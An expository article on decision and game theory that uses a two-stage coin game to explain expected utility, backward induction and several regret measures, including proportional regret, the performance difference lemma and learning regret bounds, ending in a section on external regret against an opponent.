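# Measuring how close a strategy comes to maximizing utility in sequential decision games

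## What is being measured, and a small game to measure it on

In decision theory and game theory, a player maximizes utility by following a strategy whose results are, on average, at least as good as those of any other available strategy, as judged by a stated utility function. Few players manage this except in very small games, so it is usually more useful to measure how far a player falls short. There are two main ways to do this. Regret is the utility a strategy loses relative to a benchmark, such as the best available strategy. Rank scores report how high a strategy, or the outcomes it leads to, stands among the alternatives. Regret and rank can order the same two strategies differently because rank scores ignore the size of the differences in utility.

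### Why a yes or a no is not enough

Economists ran into this problem when they tested whether consumers and firms optimize. The usual test takes a record of choices, such as a household's purchases at various prices, and checks a list of inequalities that must hold if the household was maximizing some utility function. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, argued that such tests are too sharp, because violating any inequality means failing, whether the mistake was ruinous or cost a few cents. He thought statistical tests, which allow for error, were little better. With enough data they reject anyone who is not exactly optimal, and the test statistic gives little indication of how far from optimal the choices were. He also found exact optimization an uninteresting hypothesis, since it is so unlikely to be true of anyone.

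Varian proposed measuring the violation in units that people care about, such as profit. Suppose a firm earned 100 when another plan, feasible at the same prices, would have earned 104. The score is the extra profit as a share of the profit made, here 4 per cent. For anyone who wants a cut-off, he suggested 5 per cent, which is only a convention borrowed from significance tests. Varian's *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests* (1990) applies an index of this kind to 38 consumers and finds that their choices are very close to optimizing. According to *Are consumers rational?*, researchers now customarily add a measure of this kind to the yes-or-no test.

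Varian also observed that a basket of goods can differ greatly from the best basket in its quantities and still be worth almost as much to the buyer. How far behaviour is from the best behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how much utility is lost. The same is true in games, so a count of wrong moves is a poor guide to how well someone played.

A measure of closeness needs a game, a strategy to score, and a standard to score it by, which is either a utility function or a ranking. The standard has to come before the scoring. Critics of utility theory often object that one can describe any system at all as a maximizer, simply by picking a utility function that rewards whatever the system did. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* meets the objection by pointing out that the description has content once the utility is over something specific, such as the state in which things end. Hence the term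 *fixed global utility*: one numerical function over complete plays or final outcomes, which the scorer sets in advance and does not change from move to move. (When nobody knows the player's utility function, other methods have to take over.)

### The two-stage example

A *sequential decision game* is a decision problem in which one or more players make several moves in order, possibly with chance events, leading to an outcome. The textbook version is the extensive game, which dates back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 15*, define it by a set of players, the sequences of actions that can occur (histories), a rule for who moves after each unfinished history, and each player's preferences over the finished ones. Chance can be added as another mover with known probabilities, but the players must then also have preferences over lotteries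 whose prizes are finished histories.

The test game has one player and one fair coin. The player picks Safe or Risky. After picking Risky, the player sees how the coin landed and then moves again. The five outcomes have utilities A = 100, B = 90, C = 40, D = 10 and E = 0.

| Decision point | Options |
|---|---|
| Start | Safe or Risky |
| After Safe | B (90) or D (10) |
| After Risky, heads | A (100) or C (40) |
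| After Risky, tails | C (40) or E (0) |

Two different plays end in C, one after heads and one after tails. The player values them equally, so they count as one outcome.

A *strategy* is a rule that says what a player does at every decision point the player could reach. Writers on learning systems call this a "policy", which the textbook chapter *Sequential Decisions*, from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defines as a specification of what the agent should do under all contingencies. Osborne and Rubinstein take "every decision point" literally, so a strategy that opens with Safe must still include an instruction for Risky and heads, although a player who follows the strategy will never need it. Osborne (2005), in *Strategic and extensive games*, interprets such instructions as what the player would do after reaching that point by mistake. The example has four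 decision points with two options each, so this strict definition gives 2⁴ = 16 strategies.

Most of the sixteen strategies differ only in instructions that never come into play. Merging the duplicates leaves six, which Osborne and Rubinstein call reduced strategies. Safe-B and Safe-D each stand for four of the original sixteen, and each of the four Risky strategies stands for two. Merging doesn't change the expected utility of a player who carries out each strategy without error, so six is enough for now. If a score counts strategies, its definition will have to specify which list it uses.

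In games with hidden information, a player cannot tell some histories apart, as when a card player cannot see the opponent's hand. Under Osborne's general definition, a strategy gives one instruction for each group of indistinguishable histories. Players may also randomize by assigning a probability to each option instead of choosing one.

### Expected utility and the best strategy

A strategy does not determine the outcome when a coin is involved, only the probabilities of outcomes. Its *expected utility* is the average of the utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

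EU(s) = Σ P_s(o) · U(o),

where the sum runs over all outcomes o, P_s(o) is the probability that strategy s ends in o, and U(o) is the utility of o. This is the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives for a single act, with a strategy in place of the act. Decision theorists disagree about how to define the probabilities when somebody has predicted the player's choice and acted on the prediction. The odds of the coin do not depend on anything the player picks, so the dispute makes no difference here.

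The name of a Risky strategy lists the choice after heads and then the choice after tails. Risky-AC takes A on heads and C on tails, for an expected utility of ½ · 100 + ½ · 40 = 70.

| Strategy | Outcomes | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-B | B for certain | 90 |
| Risky-AC | A or C, ½ each | 70 |
| Risky-AE | A or E, ½ each | 50 |
| Risky-CC | C for certain | 40 |
| Risky-CE | C or E, ½ each | 20 |
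| Safe-D | D for certain | 10 |

The average result of random play depends on how random play is defined. A player who chooses at random at every decision gets 50 on average after Safe and 45 after Risky, so 47.5 overall. The plain average over the sixteen full strategies is also 47.5, but over the six reduced ones it is about 46.7, because merging the duplicates changes how much each kind of play counts.

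The table supports the warning about counting wrong moves. Safe-D and Risky-AC each contain exactly one mistake, but Safe-D loses 80 and Risky-AC loses 20. Safe-D differs from Safe-B only in its last move, while Risky-AC opens with the wrong move and plays perfectly from then on.

*Backward induction* finds the best strategy without listing them all. It starts at the end of the game:

1. After heads, A beats C, 100 to 40.
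2. After tails, C beats E, 40 to 0.
3. After Safe, B beats D, 90 to 10.
4. With those choices settled, Risky is worth ½ · 100 + ½ · 40 = 70 and Safe is worth 90, so the player opens with Safe.

The resulting strategy has an instruction for all four decision points. It chooses Safe and then B, and would choose A on heads and C on tails if play reached those points. Osborne and Rubinstein prove that in any finite game where players see all earlier moves, the procedure yields strategies that no player can improve on from any point onward. Their proof uses a lemma showing that a strategy is optimal in this sense if no change to a single action gives a gain, so there is no need to check changes to several actions together.

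Backward induction deals with each situation once instead of listing every combination of choices. This saves little work in a game with four decisions, but the saving grows fast as decisions depend on more observations. A yes-or-no decision that depends on n yes-or-no observations has 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible rules, which is over four billion for n = 5. The artificial intelligence textbook's fire-alarm problem has only two decisions, whether to check for smoke and whether to call for help. The first depends on one yes-or-no observation and the second on three, which already makes 4 · 2⁸ = 1,024 policies.

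The calculation still has to visit every situation, which is often infeasible. Chess is finite if a threefold repetition ends the game in a draw, and Osborne and Rubinstein conclude that either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. Nobody knows which, because nobody can finish the calculation. When the maximum is unknown, as it is in chess, a scorer has to measure strategies against a weaker standard.

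Backward induction also assumes that the player will judge the last moves by the same utility function as the first. The standard example of a player whose preferences change is Ulysses, whose choice a newer edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out as a decision tree. Before he sails, Ulysses would most like to hear the sirens unbound and then go home. His second choice is to go home tied to the mast, and his last is to stay on the island forever. He knows that once he hears the song he will want to stay. A naive planner sails unbound, expecting to continue home, but stays on the island. A planner who reasons backward from his own future preferences has himself tied up. Using a fixed global utility from before the voyage settles which preferences count. Whether Ulysses's score should be lowered for his discomfort at the mast still depends on whether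 the benchmark includes sailing unbound and then going home, a strategy he knew he would not carry out. The conflict does not arise for a player with stable preferences who maximizes expected utility and updates beliefs in the standard way. The economist Peter Hammond argued that only such a player can plan to follow any path that looks best at the start, though defenders of rival theories reject his assumptions.

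### What the numbers mean

The utilities of the five outcomes carry more information than their order, and the best strategy in the example depends on the extra information.

An *ordinal* utility function records only which outcome is better, so any numbers in the right order will do, whether 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 or 100, 90, 40, 10, 0. The earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that such a function exists for a finite set of options if the player can compare any two of them and the comparisons never form a cycle. However, averages of ordinal utilities are meaningless. In the encyclopedia's example, an even chance of prizes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of prizes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Relabeling the 5 as a 10 preserves the order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, which is higher than the first's.

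The same thing happens in the two-stage example if B falls from 90 to 60. The order is still A, B, C, D, E, and the last moves in the backward induction are unchanged because B still beats D. But Safe is now worth 60 and Risky is still worth 70, so the best strategy is Risky-AC. Any value of B between 40 and 100 is consistent with the ranking, but Safe is better than Risky only if B is above 70.

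Risky-AC does at least as well as the other three Risky strategies however the coin lands, and Safe-B beats Safe-D. A scorer who knows only the order of the outcomes can therefore rule out four of the six strategies, but can't choose between Safe-B and Risky-AC, because either can be the best of the six, depending on B.

Choosing between them requires *cardinal* utility, which also fixes the ratios of differences between outcomes. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, showed how to measure it using gambles. The player chooses between B for certain and a lottery that yields A with probability p and E otherwise, and we adjust p until the player is indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.9, B has a utility of 90 on a scale where E is 0 and A is 100. If it happens at p = 0.6, B has a utility of 60. The two versions of the example therefore describe two different players,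 who rank all five outcomes in the same order but disagree about how much risk of E is worth running for A.

This only works if the player's preferences between gambles are consistent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern stated the requirements as a set of axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists. The player can compare any two lotteries, and the comparisons never run in a circle. If one lottery lies between two others in preference, some mixture of the outer two is as good as the middle one (continuity). Mixing each of two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them (independence). If these axioms hold, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks all lotteries as the player does.

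Independence is the axiom people break. In Maurice Allais's well-known example, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. When a 66% chance of $2,400 is removed from both options, the same people prefer the remaining 33% chance of $2,500 to the remaining 34% chance of $2,400. No utility function over amounts of money can make both choices maximize expected utility. A score based on expected utility would therefore count this pair of choices as an error, though the person might reply that the standard is wrong. Economists also had reservations about cardinal utility. According to Baccelli and Mongin (2016), they have been reluctant to accept it since the turn to ordinal utility in the early twentieth century, even after von Neumann and Morgenstern's work.

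Even where the axioms hold, they leave two things open. The choice of 0 for E and 100 for A was arbitrary, just as the freezing point of water is an arbitrary zero for temperature. Once those two numbers are in place, the indifference lotteries determine all the others. So if U represents a player's preferences, then so does

V = αU + β, with α > 0,

and no function of any other form does. The lecture note *Expected Utility*, by Denti (2015), goes through the proof. One direction takes a line. Because the probabilities of a strategy's outcomes add up to 1, the expected value of αU + β is α · EU(s) + β, and this puts all strategies in the same order as EU(s) does.

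Doubling every utility in the example and then adding 50 raises Safe-B from 90 to 230 and Risky-AC from 70 to 190. Safe-B is still best, but the gap between them grows from 20 to 40, because the size of a utility difference depends on the chosen unit. The gap is one fifth of the distance from E to A on both scales. Risky-AC's percentage of the best expected utility, however, rises from 78 to 83 per cent even though the strategy is the same, so neither percentage measures how good the strategy is.

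A constant added to a utility function must be added to every outcome, including those worth 0. *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations* shows how easily one can be missed. Vanilla is worth 3 and chocolate 8, so a 50 per cent chance of chocolate (4) beats vanilla for certain (3). Adding 4 to only the two flavours makes the certain vanilla seem better, 7 to 6. The gamble's other outcome, no ice cream, must also go up from 0 to 4, which raises the gamble to 8. In the two-stage example, E is easy to overlook in the same way, because its zero can be mistaken for the absence of an outcome.

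Two players' utilities also have no common unit. The encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* entry stresses that two people may rank every lottery identically even if one cares intensely about the outcomes and the other barely cares. A shortfall of 20 for one player is therefore not the same loss as a shortfall of 20 for another, unless there are separate grounds for putting them on a common scale.

### The scores and their inputs

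The scores differ mainly in how much of this information they use. Regret uses the cardinal utilities. An outcome-rank score uses only the order of the outcomes, but it usually also requires a default distribution, meaning the probabilities of the outcomes if the player did not optimize. A strategy percentile requires a ranking of whole strategies. In a game with chance moves, the order of the outcomes does not determine that ranking, as Safe-B and Risky-AC show, so ranking strategies often requires the cardinal utilities. Varian's kind of index needs no utility function and uses the choices themselves.

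| Score | What it reports | Input besides the game and the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Utility lost against a benchmark | A cardinal utility function and a benchmark |
| Outcome-rank score, including bits of optimization | How high the outcomes stand in a ranking | A ranking of outcomes and, for most versions, a default distribution |
| Strategy percentile | Share of alternative strategies that do no better | A ranking of strategies and a weight for each alternative |
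| Consistency index | How far recorded choices depart from maximizing any one utility function | A record of choices and of the options the player passed over |

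## Computing regret against a fixed utility function

When one player faces only chance, computing regret takes three steps. The scorer fixes the utility function and the rules of the game, finds the highest expected utility that any strategy can reach, and subtracts the expected utility of the strategy under review:

regret(s) = EU(s*) − EU(s),

where s* is a best strategy. In the two-stage example s* is Safe-B, worth 90, so Risky-AC has a regret of 20 and Safe-D a regret of 80. Regret defined this way is never negative, and it is zero only for an optimal strategy. Despite the name, the player need not feel anything about it.

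### What the scorer has to fix

The formula requires cardinal utilities, the probability of every chance event, and a full list of the player's available strategies. If the list omits the best strategy, the computed regret will be too small. For example, a scorer who omitted Safe would give Risky-AC a perfect score.

The scorer must also decide when a play ends. Board games have rules for this, but a warehouse manager's problem can go on indefinitely. The usual solution is to give every move a reward and add up the rewards, either over a set number of moves or with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Discounting multiplies the weight of a reward by γ for each move of delay.

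Discounting can change which strategy is best. Suppose the outcomes after Safe arrive three moves later than the outcomes after Risky, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. B is then worth 90 · 0.9³ ≈ 65.6 by comparison, so Risky-AC, at 70, becomes the best strategy and Safe-B has a regret of 4.4. The horizon and the discount factor are therefore part of the utility function that the scorer fixes in advance.

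### Adding up the losses at each decision

Backward induction has already given the best expected utility from every decision point onward. The loss from a choice is how much it lowers that value.

| Decision point | Best expected utility from there | Inferior option | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | Risky | 20 |
| After Safe | 90 | D | 80 |
| After Risky, heads | 100 | C | 60 |
| After Risky, tails | 40 | E | 40 |

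A strategy's regret is the sum of its losses at each decision, weighted by the probability that it reaches that decision. Risky-AE loses 20 at the first move and another 40 after tails, which happens half the time, so its regret is 20 + ½ · 40 = 40. This agrees with the subtraction, 90 − 50. Risky-CE makes a mistake at every decision it reaches, so its regret is 20 + ½ · 60 + ½ · 40 = 70.

The sum works because the effects of chance cancel out on average, leaving only the losses from the player's choices. In a single play of Risky-AE, the best attainable expected utility starts at 90, and choosing Risky lowers it to 70. If the coin lands tails, it drops to 40, and choosing E then takes it to 0, the utility of the outcome. If the coin lands heads, it rises to 100 and stays there. The coin is equally likely to raise or lower the figure by 30, so its average effect is zero.

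This argument depends on the utility function staying fixed during play. The intermediate values cancel only if the value at the end of one move equals the value at the start of the next. If the scorer used one function to value the positions after Risky and another to value the final outcomes, the losses would no longer add up to the gap between the two strategies.

The general result is the *performance difference lemma*, which comes from Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. Their setting is a Markov decision process, a model in which each action earns a reward and determines the odds of the next state. The lemma compares any two strategies. If one of the two is the optimum, it gives, for a game of H moves,

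regret(s) = Σ E_s[V*(x_h) − Q*(x_h, a_h)], summed over moves h = 0, …, H − 1.

Here x_h is the situation at move h and a_h is the action that s takes there. V*(x) is the best expected utility from x onward, and Q*(x, a) is the expected utility of taking action a at x and playing optimally afterwards. The average is over the situations that s itself leads to. Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, proves the version for endless discounted play and leaves the version for a fixed number of moves as an exercise.

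With discount factor γ, regret equals the average loss per move, weighted toward earlier moves, divided by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, an average loss of 0.1 per move gives a regret of 10. A long series of small mistakes can therefore add more regret than one large mistake.

The scorer can also apply the lemma the other way round, by going through the situations that the *optimal* strategy visits and computing what each optimal move would gain if the player then went back to the scored strategy. The total is the same, but it can be split very differently among the moves. Risky-AC stands for two full strategies, which differ only in an instruction after Safe that is never used. If that instruction is D, changing only the first move to Safe leads to D and a utility of 10, which is 60 less than the current 70. Changing D to B then gains 80, so the sum is again 20.

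A player using this version of Risky-AC would find no mistake in any decision they actually meet. Given how the strategy continues, Risky is the better opening, and the choices after heads and tails are correct. The strategy's only local fault is at a decision point it never reaches. Kakade and Langford describe a mismatch in which small improvements to a strategy depend on the situations it visits now, while its distance from the optimum depends on the situations an optimal strategy would visit. A strategy can therefore have considerable regret even if the player finds no mistakes along its usual path.

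### How much the benchmark may know

Safe-B has no regret by the definition so far. But suppose somebody tosses the coin whatever the player chooses. If it lands heads, Risky would have led to A, worth 10 more than B. A player who foresaw the toss would take A on heads and B on tails, for an average of ½ · 100 + ½ · 90 = 95. Safe-B gets 90, so its regret against that benchmark is 5.

This is *hindsight regret*, which Leonard Savage introduced in 1951. *Risk-averse regret minimization in multi-stage stochastic programs* (Poursoltani, Delage and Georghiou, 2021) describes a range of benchmarks with partial foresight that fall between hindsight regret and the ordinary kind. Each is defined by the number of steps Δ that the benchmark player can see ahead. One of the paper's examples is a three-day production problem with two factories and uncertain demand. At Δ = 0, the benchmark planner knows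 only what the real planner knows. At Δ = 1, the benchmark planner sees demand one stage early, and at Δ = 2, knows the whole sequence from the start. In the coin game, Δ = 1 already gives complete foresight.

Extra foresight can never lower the benchmark, because the planner can ignore it. Regret therefore stays the same or rises as Δ grows. If the scorer averages over chance events, foresight adds the same constant to every strategy's regret, so their ranking doesn't change. In the coin game the constant is 5. Of Risky-AC's hindsight regret of 25, 5 comes from lacking information that the player could not have had, and 20 comes from choosing a worse strategy.

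The order can change if the scorer does something other than average. In Poursoltani and colleagues' example, a manager chooses among three projects without knowing which of two scenarios will occur:

| Project | Payoff in scenario 1 | Payoff in scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 3 |

The manager thinks the probability of scenario 1 is either 80 per cent or zero, and judges each project by the higher of the two resulting expected regrets. If the benchmark is a single project chosen in advance, project A is best, with a regret of 2.4 compared with 3 for C. If the benchmark is the best project in whichever scenario occurs, C is best, with a regret of 3 compared with 3.2 for A. Anyone who scores projects by their higher expected regret therefore has to state which benchmark they used.

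The difference disappears again if the scorer reports only the worst case. Safe-B's worst case is a loss of 10, when the coin lands heads, and the player could have secured the extra 10 in that case without foresight by opening with Risky. Poursoltani and colleagues prove that the difference disappears for worst-case regret in general, provided the moves allowed at each stage do not depend on information the player has yet to receive.

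### Whether forgone options count

Regret also depends on where in the game it is measured from. Risky-AC has a regret of 20 from the start of the game but none from just after the first move, because by then Safe is no longer available and AC is the best way to continue.

Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, examine whether such forgone options belong in the comparison. They use hindsight regret and a player who has no probabilities, and who therefore picks the plan with the smallest worst-case regret. Their example is a student with an exam in two days. She can study on both days, play and then study, or play on both. The exam may turn out easy or hard. The following utilities fit the conditions they set:

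| Plan | Easy exam | Hard exam | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Play both days | 7 | 2 | 8 |

The best possible result is 7 if the exam is easy and 10 if it is hard, and the last column shows each plan's regret relative to those results. On the first day, the student chooses to play and then study. On the second day, she can no longer study on both days. If she drops that option from the comparison, the best result with a hard exam falls from 10 to 4. The worst-case regret is then 3 for studying and 2 for playing, so she plays again. She abandons her plan without learning anything new about the exam, which is how Halpern and Leung explain procrastination. If she keeps the lost option in the comparison, the regrets are still 6 for studying and 8 for playing, so she studies.

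Halpern and Leung prove that such reversals cannot happen if the player learns nothing new and always compares against the original set of plans. If the player does learn something, keeping the forgone options is still necessary to rule out reversals in general, but not sufficient. A well-known argument for leaving them out, based on what decision theorists call consequentialism, is that only the consequences still open to the player matter and it is irrational to let a choice depend on options that are gone. Halpern and Leung answer that the student who remembers the lost option behaves more sensibly than the one who forgets it.

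A scorer who uses expected utility doesn't need to settle this dispute. Counting Safe as an option after the player has chosen Risky adds 20 to the regret of all four Risky strategies, so it cannot change which of them is best. The choice of starting point then depends only on whom the scorer wants to assess. The 20 should count against the player who chose Risky, but not against a substitute who takes over after that move.

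### Putting regret on a scale

A regret of 20 is hard to interpret without knowing how much was at stake, so regret is usually divided by a reference value, and three are common. Risky-AC's regret is 22 per cent of the optimum (20/90), 25 per cent of the range from the best strategy to the worst (20/80), and 47 per cent of the gap between the optimum and random play (20/42.5). Random play, which chooses each available option with equal probability, is worth 47.5.

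Dividing by the optimum works poorly because the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary. The table shows what happens to each measure when the scorer doubles every utility or adds 50 to each.

| Measure for Risky-AC | Original utilities | Doubled | Raised by 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Share of the optimum | 22% | 22% | 14% |
| Share of the range from best to worst | 25% | 25% | 25% |
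| Share of the gap between optimum and random play | 47% | 47% | 47% |

Subtracting 90 from every utility would be even worse, because the optimum would be zero and the second measure would be undefined. A share of the optimum makes sense only when zero is not an arbitrary point on the scale, as with money earned.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same two complaints, that absolute regret changes when the reward function is multiplied and that regret relative to the optimum changes when it is shifted. His alternative, *proportional regret*, is

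(V* − V_s) / (V* − V_min),

where V* is the value of the best strategy, V_s that of the strategy under review, and V_min that of the worst. If all strategies are equally good, he sets it to zero. For Risky-AC it gives (90 − 70)/(90 − 10) = 0.25, the third row of the table. A constant added to every utility cancels in both differences, and a positive multiplier cancels in the division, so the result survives both changes. It runs from 0 for an optimal strategy to 1 for the worst one. Reversing the player's preferences turns 0.25 into 0.75.

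When rewards come move by move, the constant has to be added to the total for each complete play. Adding 5 to the reward for every move is harmless in the coin game, where every play has two moves, but where plays differ in length it would favour the longer ones and could change the best strategy. The problem doesn't arise in Turner's model because play never ends.

Dividing by the range also has a weakness, because the score then depends on the worst strategy, even if nobody would use it. Suppose the game offered a third option after Safe, with a utility of −910. The range would grow from 80 to 1,000, and Risky-AC's proportional regret would fall from 25 per cent to 2 per cent, although neither the strategy nor the optimum had changed. The share of the gap to random play would also fall, from 47 per cent to about 10 per cent, because a random player would sometimes pick the new option.

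Using random play as the baseline shows whether a player does better than chance. A score above 100 per cent is worse than random, and Safe-D scores 188 per cent. But the scorer has to define random play. If it means drawing one of the six reduced strategies at random, Risky-AC scores 46 per cent. The choice of definition makes little difference here, but it could make a large one in a game where some openings lead to many more strategies than others.

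None of these percentages makes losses comparable between players or between games. The simplest safeguard is to report the best and worst possible expected utilities, the expected utility of random play, and the expected utility the strategy achieved, so that readers can work out whichever ratio they need.

### When the scorer cannot compute the values exactly

In large games nobody can find the optimum, but a scorer can still bound a strategy's regret. Any other strategy with a known value gives a lower bound, because the optimum is at least as good. The upper bound comes from the average score of a player who knows the chance events in advance. This is often easier to compute than the optimum, because that player faces no uncertainty. For example, a scorer who knows only that Safe-B is worth 90, Risky-AC is worth 70, and a player with foresight averages 95 can conclude that Risky-AC's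 regret is between 20 and 25.

Kakade and Langford give an upper limit that does not require the optimum's value. The scorer starts plays from a variety of situations and estimates how much the strategy would gain, on average, from the best change to a single move. If that gain is below ε, regret is at most

ε/(1 − γ) · M,

where M compares how often an optimal strategy and the scored one visit each situation, and takes the largest ratio. M is infinite if the optimal strategy goes somewhere the scored one never does, which is why starting from a variety of situations matters. The faulty version of Risky-AC shows both the use and the cost of this method. Checking all four decision points equally often uncovers the bad instruction after Safe, worth 80 at that point and 20 on average. The optimal strategy always visits Start and After Safe, four times the weight that the check gives them, so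 the bound for this two-move game is 4 · 20 = 80. That is correct but useless, since 80 is the whole distance between the best and the worst strategy.

If the scorer estimates expected utilities from sample plays, the estimates contain error. For outcomes between 0 and 100, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, shows that 738 independent plays are enough to come within 5 of the true value with 95 per cent confidence. Coming within 1 takes up to 18,445 plays, about 25 times as many. Kakade and Langford use the same inequality to decide how many plays their algorithm needs. Their algorithm tries actions at random to estimate the gains at individual decisions, so the number of plays also grows with the square of the number of actions.

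Sampling also fails when the sampled plays never reach the states that give rewards. Kakade and Langford describe a corridor in which two of the three actions lead left, while the goal is at the right-hand end. In a corridor of about 50 states, a player who chooses at random needs about 10¹⁵ moves on average to reach the goal. A scorer who watched a million plays of ordinary length would see no rewards and might conclude that the player's regret was zero.

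A less obvious error is to use the highest of several noisy estimates as the benchmark. Suppose the scorer plays each of the six reduced strategies once, tossing the coin separately for each Risky strategy, and takes the highest result. Safe-B gives 90. Risky-AC and Risky-AE each give 100 if their coin lands heads. At least one of them does so three times in four, so the benchmark averages 97.5 instead of 90. If all the strategies shared one toss, the average would be 95, the same as the hindsight benchmark, because the scorer would be choosing the best strategy after seeing the toss. Playing each strategy more times reduces the error. The scorer can remove the upward bias by choosing the best strategy on one set of plays and estimating its value on a fresh set, though the chosen strategy may be worse than the true optimum.

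The model of the game may also be wrong. If the coin lands heads with probability p, Risky-AC is worth 40 + 60p, which exceeds Safe-B's 90 when p is above 5/6. A scorer who believes the coin is fair will assign Risky-AC a regret of 20. But if p is actually 0.9, Risky-AC is optimal and Safe-B has a regret of 4. The lecture notes *Approximate Planning* extend the performance difference lemma to such cases. One version compares the same strategy in two models, and another compares different strategies in different models.

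### Regret while the player is learning

Often the player does not know p, and must learn it by playing the coin game many times, seeing the coin only after choosing Risky. If the coin is fair, each trial of Risky-AC lowers expected utility by 20. Ten trials lose 200 in total, which is only 0.2 per play over 1,000 plays. But a player who stops after ten trials could be unlucky, give up on a coin with p = 0.9, and lose 4 on every play from then on. A good learner therefore keeps experimenting, but less and less often.

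Researchers who study learning systems measure this with *total regret*, which is the expected total reward of an optimal strategy over T steps minus the reward the learner collected. Total regret includes all the reward lost while learning, so it can be large even for a learner that ends up playing perfectly. Researchers therefore look at whether the average regret per step goes to zero as T grows.

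Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, answer it for Markov decision processes with S states and A actions in each. Their bound also depends on the *diameter* D. For any two states, take the quickest strategy for getting from one to the other and count the steps it needs on average. D is the largest such number. Their algorithm's total regret is at most of the order of

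D · S · √(A · T),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Because the total grows with √T, a hundred times as many steps cut the bound on average regret to about a tenth. They also show that no algorithm can guarantee a total below the order of √(D · S · A · T). Some regret is therefore unavoidable, for the same reason that Safe-B has a hindsight regret of 5: the benchmark player knows something at the outset that the learner has to discover.

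Boone and Gaujal (2025) describe how the leading algorithms for this problem work. The learner keeps a set of models that fit the data so far and follows the strategy that would do best if the most favourable of them were true. In the coin game, this means playing Risky as long as a p above 5/6 remains plausible. The learner keeps each strategy for a period called an episode before recalculating. Boone and Gaujal change only the rule that ends an episode, and report regret at least as low as before, both in theory and in experiments.

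The diameter appears in these bounds because a learner must be able to recover from its experiments. A single wrong move can set it back about D steps, the time it may take to return. Turner bounds such losses in terms of proportional regret. Suppose a player follows any strategy for t moves, however bad, but stays where it can certainly get back to the starting point in k moves, and then switches to the optimal strategy. Its proportional regret is at most 1 − γ^(t+k). For ten bad moves and five to return, this bound is 14 per cent at γ = 0.99 and 1.5 per cent at γ = 0.999. The loss is zero if only the long-run average reward counts.

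If the learner can make a move it can never undo, D is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds. For example, a learner might have to choose between two doors that lock behind it. Every move yields a utility of 1 behind one door and 0 behind the other. Any learner that cannot tell the doors apart will have an average regret of at least ½ per move in one of the two possible arrangements, however long it plays.

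*Online Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Deterministic Transitions* considers learners who can get trapped like this, and suggests that the fair comparison at each step is with the best reward still achievable in the learner's current part of the environment. This leaves out forgone options, so a learner behind the wrong door would have no regret, which seems right if the choice was blind. When both arrangements are equally likely, every strategy has an expected reward of ½ per move, and the whole loss comes from lacking information that nobody could have had.

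But suppose a sign beside the doors identified the good one, and the learner did not stop to read it. Reading the sign first would have led to the good door every time, so the learner's loss of ½ per move is now the result of a mistake. A comparison that begins behind the door still counts this loss as zero regret. When mistakes can be permanent, the scorer also needs to measure regret from the start, against the best strategy for a player who begins with the same information.

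## Computing regret when other players respond

Suppose that after Risky an opponent, rather than a coin, decides between heads and tails. As with a biased coin, Risky-AC is worth 40 + 60q, where q is now the probability that the opponent picks heads, and Safe-B is still worth 90. The optimum is the larger of the two, so it depends on q, and q is not part of the rules of the game:

regret(Safe-B) = max(0, 60q − 50)

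regret(Risky-AC) = max(0, 50 − 60q)

Safe-B has zero regret until q exceeds 5/6, after which its regret rises to 10 at q = 1. A *best response* is a strategy that does best against given behaviour by the other players. Safe-B is a best response to an opponent who picks heads half the time, but not to one who picks heads nine times in ten.

A scorer therefore needs to know q, but a player who opens with Safe never gives the opponent a chance to move. *Regret in Games* (Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin, 2026) discusses a similar case, in which a player can stay out of a game and get 2, or go in and get 5 if the other player responds with a and −1 if the response is b. Someone who stays out never learns what the response would have been, so their regret depends on the probability α they give to a. It is zero up to α = ½ and 6α − 3 above that. The paper studies regret as a feeling that people anticipate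 and try to avoid, but an outside scorer also has to estimate a move that nobody made.

If the player had acted differently, the opponent might have too. Some definitions of regret hold the opponent's moves fixed, while others account for how the opponent would have reacted.

### Regret against recorded moves

The simplest approach is to play many rounds and treat the opponent's recorded moves as fixed. Suppose the opponent writes down heads or tails before every round and shows it afterwards, even if the player chose Safe. The scorer can then work out what any other strategy would have earned against the same list. *External regret* compares the player's total with that of the best single strategy:

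external regret = max_s Σ U(s, b_t) − Σ U(s_t, b_t),

where s_t is the player's strategy in round t, b_t is the opponent's move, and both sums run over all T rounds. The benchmark player has hindsight, but must use the same strategy in every round.

For example, let the opponent alternate between heads and tails for 100 rounds, while the player spots the pattern and makes a few mistakes.

| Opponent's move | Player's strategy | Rounds | Utility per round | Total |
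|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Risky-AC | 48 | 100 | 4,800 |
| Heads | Risky-CC | 2 | 40 | 80 |
| Tails | Safe-B | 46 | 90 | 4,140 |
| Tails | Safe-D | 4 | 10 | 40 |

The player earns 9,060. The best fixed strategy, Safe-B, would have earned 9,000, so external regret is −60. The player makes an obvious mistake in six rounds but gains enough from spotting the pattern to beat every fixed strategy.

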